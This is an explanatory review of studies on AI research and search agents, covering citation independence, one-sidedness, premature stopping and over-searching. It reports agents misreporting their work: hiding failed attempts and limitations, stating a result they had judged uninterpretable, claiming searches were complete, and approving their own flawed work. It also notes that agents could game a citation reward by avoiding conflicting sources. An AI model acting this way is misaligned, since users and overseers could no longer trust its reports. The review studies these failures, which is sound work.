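| 6. Weighing | The answer favors more authoritative, recent and consistent sources | 2 |
| Passed every check | | 85 |

The current version of the test applies the sixth check only when the sources disagree.

A rule requiring two sources would have rejected 27 of these answers, 23 of which had no valid citation. The other 229 satisfied the rule, but 37% of them had a single root. Requiring two different websites would not have helped much either, because almost every answer passed when Zhao and colleagues defined the third check by website.

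In this test, two reporters who each interviewed witnesses to the same event count as two roots. A page that only states "multiple outlets report" something has no root of its own, so it counts under whatever it summarizes.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the problem with four trajectories that all answer "1945". A reward for correct answers would score them equally. The six checks separate them, as long as the answers have no other faults:

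| Evidence behind the answer | Where the test stops | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Two citations with separate roots | It passes | 7 |
| Three citations with one root | Independence | 3 |
| A conflicting document that the agent retrieved but ignored | Conflict | 4 |
| A conflicting document that the agent cited as support | Conflict, or an earlier check if the other citations are too few or share a root | 4 or lower |

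The labels are a convenient ranking, but they don't measure how badly an answer could mislead someone. An answer that hides a contradiction gets a higher label than one that cites three copies of a true report, only because the check for conflict comes later.

The audit covers one service and mostly Chinese text, so the 33.2% may not hold elsewhere. But other models given the same documents failed one of the first three checks more often than Yuanbao did. The failure rates were 43.8% for Yuanbao, 52.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 70.1% for Qwen3-8B and 84.2% for GPT-OSS-120B. The comparison somewhat favors Yuanbao, because only its answers had been through the correctness check.

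### What training on citations achieved

Zhao and colleagues then used the test to train Qwen3-8B. They fixed the question, the search and the documents it returned, and let the model write only the final answer. A small judge model applied the six checks and turned the label $y$ into a reward between 0 and 1:

$$\text{reward} = \frac{y-1}{6}$$

The reward did not depend on whether the answer was correct. After 200 training steps, a different judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, labeled the model's answers to 512 questions.

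| Label | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no valid citation) | 186 | 20 |
| 2 (one source) | 42 | 4 |
| 3 (one evidence root) | 123 | 172 |
| 4 (conflict missed) | 63 | 110 |
| 5 (agreement or conflict poorly reported) | 53 | 123 |
| 6 (conflict poorly weighed) | 20 | 33 |
| 7 (passed) | 25 | 50 |
| Mean | 2.83 | 4.19 |

The mean rose by 1.36, mostly because the model began to cite its sources. Among answers with a valid citation, the mean rose only from 3.88 to 4.32. Had it stayed at 3.88, the extra citations would still have produced about two thirds of the overall gain. Some of the gain may come from writing citations in the required format. In 74 of 256 runs, Qwen3-4B, a smaller model in the same family, stated in its reasoning that it meant to cite something, but it wrote a citation in the required format in only eight of those 74.

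The model also got somewhat better at using separate roots. Of the answers that reached the independence check, 43% failed it before training and 35% afterward. The number of one-root answers still rose, from 123 to 172, because many more answers reached the check.

Some of those 172 may have been as good as the documents allowed. If every supporting document has the same root, an honest answer can't get a label above 3 without another search, which the model had no way to run. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to make better use of documents it already has, but leaves open whether the same reward would teach an agent to find a second root.

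It might even teach an agent that chooses its own searches to avoid retrieving conflicting documents. The agent could improve its label this way, because it would have no conflict to miss, explain or weigh.

The labels don't measure truth either. An answer that accurately reports two independent but mistaken pages can get a 7, while a correct answer with no citation gets a 1. Zhao and colleagues did not measure whether the trained model's answers became more accurate, and they recommend using the test alongside a correctness check.

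The reward also depends on the judge. Their judge gave the right label in 83.9% of 1,160 test cases. When they trained with a less accurate judge, the share of answers labeled 5 or higher was about ten percentage points lower.

### One-sided answers

Sources with separate origins can still all favor the same side. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited nine public search and research systems on 303 questions, 168 of them about contested issues. The results date from August 2025, and newer models have since replaced those tested. The table shows results for the research modes, which search in several rounds and write a long report.

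| System | Sources listed | One-sided answers | Unsupported statements | Necessary sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18.3 | 54.7% | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| YouChat | 57.2 | 63.1% | 74.6% | 63.2% |
| Perplexity | 7.7 | 63.1% | 97.5% | 5.5% |
| Copilot | 3.6 | 94.8% | 90.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini | 33.2 | 80.1% | 53.6% | 33.1% |

YouChat listed three times as many sources as GPT-5, but about three quarters of its relevant statements had no support in any of them. It also never cited two thirds of the sources it listed, so the length of a report's source list is a poor guide to how well the report is supported.

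An answer counted as one-sided if it had no statement supporting one of the two sides. This standard is lenient, since one opposing statement is enough to pass. But the questions were loaded, as in "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", and a system that answers such a question as asked will tend to give one side.

The last column gives the share of listed sources in the smallest set that supports everything the full list supports. If two independent sources confirm the same statement, one of them counts as unnecessary, so a low figure can mean either that an agent padded its list or that it checked its facts twice. A language model also judged which sources supported which statements, and its judgments correlated only moderately with human ones (0.62).

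Newer figures suggest citations are still a weak point. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites results from DRACO, a set of 100 tasks based on real requests to Perplexity. The best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. DRACO uses different measures from the *DeepTRACE* audit, so these scores don't show how much has changed since then.

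*Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest later work on one-sidedness and studies how it arises. The researchers gave a public research agent a fixed set of documents for and against a claim, and scored each document from −1 (against) to 1 (for). They changed only the order of the search results, so that either supporting or opposing documents came first.

After the agent had read two documents, their average score differed by 0.58 between the two orders. By the fourth search, the agent had written a different query in 63.9% of the paired runs and read a different sequence of documents in 75.0%. The first results influenced its later searches, even though the same documents were available in both cases. This is a stress test, since real search engines don't sort pages by the side they take, but it shows how a report can cite every page accurately and still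 misrepresent the evidence.

Xiao and colleagues also tried to work out what the whole set supports from the few documents the agent had read. Their estimate starts from this formula:

$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{m} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{Y_t - m_t}{N\,p_t\,s_t}$$

A separate model predicts the score of each of the $N$ documents in advance, and $\bar{m}$ is the average prediction. For each document the agent reads, the formula takes the difference between the real score $Y_t$ and the predicted score $m_t$, then divides it by $p_t$, the probability that the agent would pick that document, and by $s_t$, the probability that the search would last that long. This gives extra weight to documents that the agent was unlikely to read. $T$ is the number of documents the agent read, and $K$ is the most it could have read. The final estimate moves halfway back toward $\bar{m}$, because a correction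 based on a few documents can be very inaccurate.

The average error was 0.573 using only the documents read, and the method reduced it to 0.229. But the predictions alone had an error of 0.240, so the correction added little. The method also needs a complete list of the documents and the agent's probability of choosing each one. It can help researchers audit an agent on a fixed collection, but no such list exists for the open web.

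### Tasks that need several sources

In *DEEPWEB-BENCH*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on research questions that can't be answered from a single page. Each of the 100 tasks is a grid that pairs eight companies or similar subjects with eight questions, such as what a carmaker's gross profit per vehicle is. The reference answers draw on an average of 3.2 web addresses from 2.4 independent publishers.

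The best system, GPT-5.5, scored 33.4%, and the average was 27.2%. Most mistakes came after the agent had found its sources. Two annotators sorted 500 failed answers by cause:

| Cause of failure | Four best models | Other five models |
|---|---|---|
| Combined the right figures incorrectly | 31% | 24% |
| Gave a precise figure that the evidence did not justify | 22% | 38% |
| Settled on one source without comment | 18% | 14% |
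| Drifted from the scope of the question | 15% | 12% |
| Failed to find a public, authoritative source | 14% | 12% |

More searching would have directly fixed only the last kind of failure. In one of the other cases, GPT-5.5 found all three figures it needed to calculate a carmaker's profit per vehicle, from the right sources, but applied the car business's profit margin to the whole company's revenue.

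Sources from different publishers can share the same root. A company's annual report and a newspaper article about it have separate publishers, but the revenue figure in both comes from the company's accounts. For a figure like this, a second root may not exist, and the annual report is a better source than any number of articles. Xie and colleagues allow for this by also grading each source by type, with official filings at the top and informal or unverified pages at the bottom.

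### Requiring a minimum number of sources

A minimum number of sources is a popular requirement because software can check it by counting. It catches answers with no source or only one, but it also rewards an agent for adding citations even when they add no evidence.

Some benchmarks have the same weakness. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) scores research agents partly on how many supported citations they give. Gemini's agent had 111 per report and Perplexity's had 31, though a larger share of Perplexity's citations were accurate (90%, compared with 81%). The count merges duplicates only when they share a web address, so an agent that cited the same press release on four websites could get credit for four citations.

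Training rewards can encourage or discourage padding. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) based 10% of an agent's reward on whether it used its search tools enough, and an agent could earn that share with searches that turned up nothing new. Most of the reward depended on the report's content and the quality of its citations, which limits the incentive to pad.

*DR Tulu* (2025) describes a reward that checks citations claim by claim. A judge decides whether the cited passages support each claim fully, partly or not at all, and an uncited claim loses credit only if it needed a citation. Once a claim has full support, citing another report can't raise its support score, whether that report is a copy of the first or independent of it. The reward therefore removes one reason to pad the citations but gives the agent no reason to look for another independent source.

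Requiring a minimum number of sources can also push an agent toward weak ones. One question in *DEEPWEB-BENCH* was about a figure that a company had never published. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly answered that the figure was not available, while Qwen 3.6 Plus gave a precise number and cited an anonymous blog. An agent that must cite two sources for every claim has a reason to add a second source that is just as weak.

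A better rule would have the agent name the evidence root of each source and either find a second root or report that it found only one. In the made-up shipyard run, the agent would have had to write "company press release" next to both articles. Zhao and colleagues have their judge list the cited documents by root, but they did not test telling the agent to do the same.

### Varied and parallel searches

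Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, found that agents commonly keep sending nearly the same query after getting useless results. They also describe agents that rely on the snippets in search results and never open the page. This makes it harder to notice when sources share an origin, because a snippet may leave out the line that credits a press release.

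There is little direct evidence that telling agents to vary their queries leads them to more evidence roots. An agent can comply by rewording its queries and still get the same pages. In the experiment by Xiao and colleagues, queries varied a lot between paired runs, but in response to whatever the agent had read first. Searching for a different kind of record would probably help more. For the shipyard, that could be a trade union's membership figures or a government filing, since neither is likely to repeat the press release.

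Parallel searches have a clearer rationale, because if an agent writes several queries before it reads any results, the first page it opens can't influence the other queries. *Explore Before Committing* (Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces many failures of research agents to choosing one direction too early, and proposes exploring a limited number of alternatives first. *Dossier* (Chabra, Ziems and colleagues) also replaces a single line of searches with parallel branches, so that an early failure to find something doesn't spoil everything that follows.

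Parallel queries can't build on one another's results. An agent can't search for the press release behind an article until it has read the article. *Hybrid Deep Searcher* describes an agent that therefore uses parallel queries for breadth and successive ones for depth. Parallel searches also don't guarantee independent sources, since three queries sent at once can easily return three articles about the same announcement.

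### Searching for contrary evidence

People tend to look for evidence that fits what they already believe. In a classic psychology experiment, participants learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 follow a hidden rule and try to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Many suspect that the numbers go up by two and propose only sets that do, so they never find out that any increasing numbers fit the rule. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) studies the same habit in language models by looking at which evidence a model chooses to test.

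*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested two instructions meant to counter this bias in agents that received or formed a hypothesis before searching. One was to look for evidence against the leading hypothesis, and the other was to open at least one source for each candidate answer.

The instruction to look for contrary evidence affected the models very differently. The Qwen agent opened contrary sources 22.5 percentage points more often, and its accuracy rose by 23.0 points. GLM's accuracy rose by 30.1 points, although its rate of opening contrary sources changed by only 1.5 points. MiniMax opened them 7.0 points more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. The instruction to read a source for each candidate barely changed Qwen's accuracy.

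These experiments were exploratory, but they suggest that whether an agent opens a contrary page is a poor measure of whether it has considered that page. GLM must have improved in some other way, perhaps by reading the same pages more critically. MiniMax's result may be due to giving too much weight to weak objections. Almost any true claim is disputed on some web page, so an agent told to find opposition will often find some.

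An agent can also satisfy this kind of rule by adding one line about critics at the end of a report. Such a report would pass the one-sidedness measure in *DeepTRACE*, but it would be less likely to pass the test from Zhao and colleagues, which requires an answer about conflicting sources to state who holds which position and then weigh those positions.

### Using separate agents

Some systems assign each side of a question to a different agent. *DOVA* (2026) describes a debate between an advocate (Bull) and a critic (Bear). Each reads everything the other has argued and has to respond to it, and the final summary gives more weight to arguments that survive several rounds. This makes it harder for the system to ignore opposing arguments, but the debate itself doesn't add new evidence. If both agents rely on the same press release, the debate may never reveal that a number in it is wrong.

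Bara found that separate agents running on the same model tend to misread a text in the same way, so they are not independent readers either. If the agents also use the same search engine and write similar queries, they may find the same pages, and a lead agent could mistake their matching reports for confirmation.

Dividing the work also creates more places where information about sources can get lost. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced citation errors through three open-source research systems in which several agents gather material and an orchestrator, or lead agent, assembles the report. In the two systems with stronger models, the main fault was made-up content among the agents gathering material and citation errors in the orchestrator. The system with a smaller model made things up at every stage. Instructing the orchestrator not to use uncited information helped, as did giving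 it the original source snippets instead of the other agents' notes. With these changes, the share of claims supported by their citations rose by 5 percentage points, and citation precision rose by 3 to 7 points.

The original text may also help an orchestrator detect that two sources got their information from the same place. If two articles take the shipyard's workforce of 1,200 from the company's press release, a note that gives only the figure and the number of articles makes them look like independent confirmation.

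## Why do agents answer too early, and what does it cost?

An agent can find a second evidence root only while it is still searching. In the made-up shipyard run, the agent saw a headline about job cuts and answered "1,200" without opening the article. Real agents often stop at a similar point. Some buy an acceptable product without looking at alternatives, and others submit a report after noting that its main result is meaningless.

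### When is the evidence enough?

*DRNOISE* (2026), which tests research agents on collections that contain misleading documents, offers a formal definition. The evidence is sufficient when only one answer is compatible with the facts found so far. Let $h_t$ be the history, as before, and $K(h_t)$ the true facts in the records the agent has read. Let $\Omega$ be the set of situations that the question allows, and $g(\omega)$ the correct answer in situation $\omega$. The answers still possible are

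$$\mathcal{A}(h_t) = \{\, g(\omega) : \omega \in \Omega \text{ and } \omega \text{ fits } K(h_t) \,\}$$

The agent can answer if this set has one member. With two or more, any answer is premature, because no rule based only on those facts can be right in every case.

In one task, the agent has to find the supplier that held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. To answer, the agent needs the certificate, a complete list of shipments and grounds for excluding the other suppliers. Finding three on-time deliveries by one supplier isn't enough, because the agent may not have seen a fourth, late one. To rule a supplier out, it needs to find only one late March delivery.

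Many current headcounts fit what the shipyard agent had read, so its answer was premature by this definition too.

An agent can't run this test itself. The researchers could because they wrote the records and knew what each one proved. Taken literally, the test would also make nearly every answer from the open web premature, since any page might be wrong. A practical version has to ignore remote possibilities, and people will disagree about which ones are remote enough to ignore.

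Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, use a looser test that a language model can apply to any run. Their benchmark, SeekBench, gives each set of search results one point if it is clear ($C_t$) and one if it contains enough information to answer the query ($Q_t$). The total is the evidence state:

$$E_t = C_t + Q_t$$

In SeekBench, a score of 2 counts as good evidence, but the judge compares the results with the agent's search query, not with the user's question. Suppose a user asks which of two film directors is older. A page with one director's date of birth can score 2, although the agent has only half of what it needs. An agent might also combine several results that each score 1 into a sound answer. SeekBench can therefore miss some premature answers and wrongly flag some sound ones as premature.

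### Right answers that came too early

A premature answer can be correct if the agent guesses well or knows the answer from training. If the shipyard's job cuts haven't taken effect yet, "1,200" may be right.

In one *DRNOISE* experiment without misleading documents, the agent built on GPT-5.4 answered 81 of 100 questions correctly but retrieved a complete chain of supporting records for only 45, so at least 36 of its correct answers came without one. Some of those answers may still have been well founded, because each task has two chains and the agent could have combined parts of both.

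An answer can also be wrong without being premature. In the supplier task with a misleading document added, the agent named the wrong supplier even though it had already retrieved enough records to identify the right one, so more searching would not have fixed the mistake.

An agent that guesses early and happens to be right gets the same accuracy score as one that gathered evidence first, but it may do badly on questions where its guesses are worse.

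### How often agents answer without good evidence

To build SeekBench, three experts labeled 190 runs containing more than 1,800 steps. Their agreement was 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4.1-mini, whose agreement with the experts was 0.73, then labeled 28,493 runs on seven question sets. Shao, Lin and colleagues left out questions the agents could answer without searching, which reduces the role of memory.

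All the agents were versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. The last four in the table had been trained with reinforcement learning to search. The answer score measures how much an answer overlaps with the reference answer.

| Agent | Answered without ever finding good evidence | Found good evidence but never answered | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 63.1% | 3.0% | 33.5 |
| The same, with worked examples | 51.1% | 2.4% | 36.0 |
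| DeepResearcher | 46.1% | 4.8% | 36.0 |
| ReSearch | 40.6% | 4.7% | 38.3 |
| ASearcher | 34.3% | 4.4% | 39.8 |
| Search-R1 | 22.6% | 18.7% | 39.3 |

Across the four trained agents, 35.3% of runs ended in an answer without good evidence. An appendix to the same paper gives 76.5% for these agents and doesn't explain the difference, so the exact share is uncertain.

The untrained agents answered at about the same point in a run whether or not they had found good evidence, and the trained ones were only slightly better at waiting for it. Something other than the evidence must have mostly determined when they stopped.

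The trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence and 8.4% of the time when they had no supporting evidence. Answering early accounts for only part of this gap, since questions with easily found evidence are probably easier in other ways too. Even with good evidence, accuracy was low, perhaps because one good search result often answers only part of a question.

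Shao, Lin and colleagues combine answering too early and waiting too long into a single calibration error for each run:

$$\text{CE} = \sum_{k=0}^{2} P(E_t = k)\,\bigl|\,P(\text{answer} \mid E_t = k) - \pi^*(k)\,\bigr|$$

The ideal policy $\pi^*$ is to answer whenever the evidence state is 2 and never otherwise, so $\pi^*(2) = 1$ and $\pi^*(0) = \pi^*(1) = 0$. The average error was only slightly lower for the trained agents (0.309) than for the untrained model (0.329), even though the trained agents answered without good evidence far less often. The formula penalizes every search after a good result, including the search for the second director's date of birth, so it is a poor guide to when to stop on questions with several parts.

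These agents date from 2025 and are tiny by current standards. Much stronger models do better on easy questions, but they can also stop early when a convenient answer is available.

### Buying the first acceptable product

*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) built nine simulated online marketplaces and asked agents to shop in them. Each request sets firm requirements, such as a price under $1,000, and preferences, such as the lowest weight. Exactly one product meets all the requirements and is best on every preference.

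Agents did each task in two versions of the marketplace. One was plain, and the other used eight common sales techniques, including sponsored placement, rankings that favor certain products, and costs that appear late. The products and their real prices were the same in both. Across five model families, agents bought the best product in 78.6% of runs in the plain version and 17.3% in the other.

The hardest tasks had 2,112 products across 88 pages of results. GPT-5.6 Sol, set to high reasoning, bought the best product in 90.0% of runs in the plain version. With the sales techniques turned on, it stopped on page 1 in all 50 runs and bought a product that met the requirements but was not the best.

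With 24 products to a page, the agent had searched about 1% of the catalog. That can be enough to find a laptop under $1,000. Unless the agent has sorted the catalog by weight, it isn't enough to identify the lightest laptop, because a lighter one could be on any of the other 87 pages. The user still gets a working laptop and has no obvious sign that a better one was for sale.

Li and colleagues then moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top of the results. The agent opened its page in all 60 runs, up from 45, and bought it in 48, up from 0. In most runs before the move, the agent had opened the page and rejected the product, so the new position must have changed how the agent judged the product as well as whether it saw it.

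In 200 randomly chosen runs, agents often stated that they had searched enough, whether the run succeeded or failed, so a user can learn very little from that statement.

More reasoning helped when there was less to search. In tasks with about 70 products and the sales techniques on, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 51.7% at low reasoning effort to 90.0% at high. When the catalog had 88 pages, the model failed every task even at high effort.

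Agents can also make thin evidence look sufficient by answering an easier question than the one the user asked. When a request gave two preferences without ranking them, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to treat the first as more important. Of the products it had looked at, it bought the one that was best on the first-mentioned preference in 45 of 50 runs, and in 41 of 50 when Li and colleagues reversed the order of the preferences.

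In other runs, the agent settled on a product before it had checked a fact that could change the decision. In one experiment, which used only costs that appear late, the search results gave the price of a product's basic version, while the product page gave the price of the version the user needed. GPT-5.6 Terra bought the product with the misleading price in 35 of 60 runs. Li and colleagues also found 23 runs in which an agent discovered the best product and then ruled it out because it had misread or forgotten a fact, most often by confusing the list price with the price to pay.

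Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol an optional tool for checking, before a purchase, whether its search was complete. With the tool available, the agent bought the best product in 66.7% of runs on the hardest tasks. The tool gave no information about the catalog, so the agent was already able to search further, and its decision to stop was a large part of the problem.

The main experiment is a stress test that uses all eight techniques at once, and it doesn't estimate how often agents fail in real shops. But many real shops use sponsored placement, which by itself reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate at low effort from 100% to 63.3% in the smaller tasks.

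### Accepting a page that states the answer

A research agent can stop just as early when a page states the answer outright. Each of the 100 tasks in *DRNOISE* has two chains of records, such as ledgers and delivery logs, that lead to the same answer, but no single record states it. *DRNOISE* then keeps the true records and adds one false document that does state an answer, such as a trade magazine's review that names the wrong supplier.

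| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Previously correct answers that switched to the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

One page among the thousands in the collection was enough to make the four stronger models lose most of their accuracy. Qwen3-32B lost little only because its accuracy was already low.

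The agent built on GPT-5.4 also searched less. Its average fell from 7.1 searches to 4.5, and the share of tasks in which it retrieved a complete chain of records fell from 45% to 16%. It retrieved at least one true record in every task, so it always had something to compare with the false document. But it had a complete chain in only 10 of the 68 tasks in which it switched to the false answer.

GPT-5.4 could resolve the conflict when it didn't have to search. Given all the records at once, it answered every question correctly, and it still got 91 of 100 right when the false document was among them. The difficulty was mainly in gathering the evidence, but not entirely. In two of the three failed runs that the researchers examined closely, the agent had already read something that contradicted the false answer.

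Even when the researchers presented the false claim as an anonymous forum post, the agent adopted it in 54.3% of the tasks it had previously got right. The rate was 82.7% when they presented the claim as an official audit report, about the same as the 84.0% for the trade magazine.

A general instruction to verify the answer against the documents raised correct answers from 12 to 28 out of 100 in the comparison run. A specific warning about summaries that directly state an answer raised them to 67, but a developer would have to know about the trap to write that warning.

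Even a small tendency to stop is costly when a check takes several steps. Suppose an agent needs $m$ more facts to refute a false claim. Before each search it stops with probability $s$, and each search it does run finds the next fact with probability $p$. In the simplest case that *DRNOISE* analyzes, with no limit on searches, the probability that the agent finds all $m$ facts before it stops is

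$$\left(\frac{(1-s)\,p}{s + (1-s)\,p}\right)^m$$

The fraction is the chance that the next fact turns up before the agent stops. If $s$ is 0.2 and $p$ is 0.5, the fraction is $0.4/0.6$, or two thirds. An agent that needs three facts will then find all three only about 30% of the time. Raising its budget won't help, because the agent ends the run itself. The researchers did not measure $s$ and $p$ for real agents, so these numbers only illustrate how the risk of stopping too early grows with the number of facts needed.

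### Giving up during long research tasks

Long tasks give an agent many more chances to stop too soon. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave eight agents 100 research tasks based mostly on recent papers. The agents, whose models included Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, had to develop an idea, search the literature, run experiments, and write and review a report. An average run took 92 steps. A judging agent then read the reports, code and logs from all 800 runs and sorted the faults it found into 45 patterns.

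One pattern is premature termination, which Fei and colleagues define as giving up at the first sign of trouble in running an experiment. This pattern and two others, in which agents persist with a poor approach, together account for only about 390 of the 12,712 faults that the judge recorded.

Agents were much more likely to finish all the stages but do one badly. In 54.9% of runs, they stopped searching the literature too soon. For example, an agent estimating the carbon footprint of argan oil found no figure for the energy used to press it, which was the most important number for the report. It didn't try the standard databases for this kind of study and completed the report using figures for rapeseed and coconut instead.

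Another agent was scored on its average across six sub-problems. It scored −12.1 on one of them and wrote in its log that this one dominated the result. After one more failed attempt at it, the agent spent the rest of the run improving a different sub-problem from 0.38 to 0.79. This raised the average by 0.07, while halving the shortfall on the sub-problem at −12.1 would have raised it by about 1.

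The most common fault, which occurred in 82.5% of runs, was to notice a serious flaw and hand in the report unchanged. One agent compared a simple method for forecasting energy use with a neural network and reported that the simple method had 22.4% less error. In its review, the agent wrote that this finding was "uninterpretable" because the neural network had barely learned anything. It still opened the abstract with the 22.4% figure, although it could have retrained the network or added another comparison with very little work.

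This agent correctly judged that its evidence was insufficient, so better judgment about when evidence is sufficient would not have helped it. Fei and colleagues point out that the system did not require the report to change in response to the review. They suggest that software could reject a report until the agent changes either the result or the claim, but they did not test this.

The percentages are approximate. The judge agreed fairly well with human experts overall (0.75 on the same scale as before), but Fei and colleagues did not publish its agreement for individual patterns. All the runs also had fixed limits on time and text, so some agents may have cut their work short because they were close to a limit.

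### Finishing early near the context limit

An Anthropic engineering post about agents that write software for hours at a time describes models that start wrapping up as they approach what they take to be the end of their context window, even when much of the task remains. Anthropic calls this "context anxiety", although its engineers observed only the early finish. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the pattern strongly.

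Compaction frees up space, but it wasn't enough to stop Sonnet 4.5 from finishing early. According to Anthropic, the same agent continues with a shortened history instead of starting fresh, so the tendency to finish early can persist. The post doesn't explain the mechanism further. One possibility is that the summary still describes a long run that seems close to its end, and the model continues as if it were. Summaries can also make stopping less reliable in other ways, as the AppWorld experiments by Min and colleagues showed.

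A complete reset worked better. The harness cleared the context window and started a new agent with a structured handover that gave the state of the work and the next steps. The new agent had plenty of room in its context window and a list of remaining tasks, so it had little reason to wrap up.

A reset makes the harness slower and more complicated, and it uses more text. The new agent also depends on the handover, so it may well repeat any search or failed attempt that the handover leaves out.

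According to the same post, Claude Opus 4.5 mostly no longer finished early, even without such help, so Anthropic removed the resets and went back to a single session with automatic compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* goes further, saying that the behavior "was gone" and that the resets had become "dead weight". Neither post gives figures, so it is hard to say how much of the problem remained. A fix for one model can add overhead without any benefit in the next, so developers need to test it again after each upgrade.

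### Agents that approve their own work

An agent that checks its own work before finishing tends to approve it. Anthropic's post describes agents confidently praising results that a person would find plainly mediocre. The tendency was strongest in design, where no test can show whether the work is good, but agents also misjudged their work on tasks with checkable results.

Anthropic therefore gave the checking to a separate agent, the evaluator. Before each stage of a project, the evaluator and the coding agent agreed on the criteria for calling it done; one stage had 27. The evaluator then opened the finished program in a browser, clicked through it as a user would and graded it. If any grade fell below a set threshold, the stage failed and the coding agent received a list of faults. The agreement fixes in advance what counts as done, much as the test in *DRNOISE* fixes in advance what would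 settle a research question.

A separate evaluator can still be too lenient. Early versions of Anthropic's evaluator found real faults, then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. Over several rounds, an engineer had to read the evaluator's logs, find judgments that seemed wrong and rewrite its instructions. Even so, Anthropic found this tuning much easier than making an agent critical of its own work. The finished evaluator still missed some faults in less obvious parts of the program.

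In one comparison, Anthropic had agents build a tool for making simple video games. A single agent produced a program that looked finished, but the characters did not respond to the controls. The version with an evaluator produced a game that worked, at more than 20 times the cost. This version also had a planning agent that expanded the request into 16 features, so the evaluator doesn't account for all of the improvement. Anthropic describes only one run of each, so the comparison is a useful example but weak evidence.

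With the newer Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic moved the evaluator's check to the end of the work. The evaluator reported that users of a music-editing program couldn't move clips along the timeline. After another round of work, it found that the record button switched on and off without recording. An agent that judged the program by its appearance could easily have called it complete. However, the evaluator only added expense on tasks the model could do reliably alone.

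### Obstacles missing from the final report

An agent sometimes has a good reason to stop before the task is complete, such as a missing file, and the user can deal with the problem if the agent reports it. But agents often leave out what went wrong. In the research runs that Fei and colleagues studied, the judge found that 78.1% overstated their findings while hiding negative results or failed attempts, and 62.2% omitted limitations serious enough to invalidate the findings.

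An early stop is harder to detect when the agent doesn't report the obstacle it met. Suppose a user asks for a summary of twelve monthly sales files and the agent can't open the one for June. If it summarizes the other eleven without mentioning June, the user gets a document that looks finished but has a total that is too low. The user might need only a minute to send the June file again, but doesn't know there is any reason to.

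## What happens when agents search for too long?

Agents can also keep searching after further calls have stopped helping. This over-searching takes time, costs money and fills the context window. Long runs also end in wrong answers more often than short ones. The extra searching causes some of these errors, but more often the run is long because the agent can't find what it needs.

### Evidence never found and evidence not used

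Liu and Zhu could check which searches helped their six agents, because people had labeled the relevant documents for every question in BrowseComp-Plus. Each question has an average of 6.1 documents with relevant evidence, including 2.9 "gold" documents, which contain enough to work out the answer. All six agents used the same search engine, so differences in what they found came from their queries.

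| Agent | Correct answers | Gold documents found | Median searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 52.0% | 33 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 64.2% | 30 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2% | 63.0% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 75.4% | 21 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 78.2% | 22 |
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 78.7% | 14 |

The most accurate agent searched the least, and the least accurate searched the most. Accuracy correlated strongly with the share of relevant documents retrieved in the first 25 searches (0.99), but only weakly with the amount of text in the context window at the end (0.16).

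Six agents are too few for these correlations to prove much, so Liu and Zhu also compared agents on the same question. On 366 questions, some agents retrieved a gold document and others didn't. Those that did were right 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%.

Liu and Zhu call an agent's failure a retrieval gap if the agent never found a gold document (one that contains the answer), and a utilization gap if it did. Better queries can close a retrieval gap, but more searching is unlikely to close a utilization gap, because the agent already has a document with the answer.

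Retrieval gaps made up 51.6% to 64.1% of failures for five of the agents. In most of these gaps, the agent had not found a single relevant document. Kimi K2.6 was the exception, with utilization gaps making up 52.0% of its failures. DeepSeek V4 Pro was almost equally accurate, but more of its failures came from not finding the evidence, so two agents with similar scores may need different fixes.

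Some utilization gaps may occur because agents don't read the documents they find. A gold document counts as found once it appears in the search results, but the agent sees only an excerpt there, and the agents typically opened one to three documents per question. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) placed a gold page at the top of an agent's first results and found that the agent often didn't open it. Putting the decisive passage into the context, instead of a neutral one, raised accuracy by 51.0 percentage points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points for Nemotron.

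Reading everything doesn't guarantee a right answer either. Liu and Zhu gave GPT-4o all the relevant documents so that it didn't have to search, and it still failed on 12.5% of the questions.

### Where the extra searches go

To see what each search contributed, Liu and Zhu divided every run into episodes, each made up of one search and any pages the agent opened before the next search. Depending on the agent, 77.5% to 93.6% of episodes added no new evidence. In most of these, the agent found nothing relevant, and in the rest it found only documents it had already retrieved. The median run had two or three episodes that added new evidence.

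Agents tended to find useful evidence early. Within five episodes, 51.9% of GLM 5.1's runs and 28.8% of Tongyi DeepResearch's had retrieved a gold document. By episode 25, every agent was within 10 percentage points of its final share.

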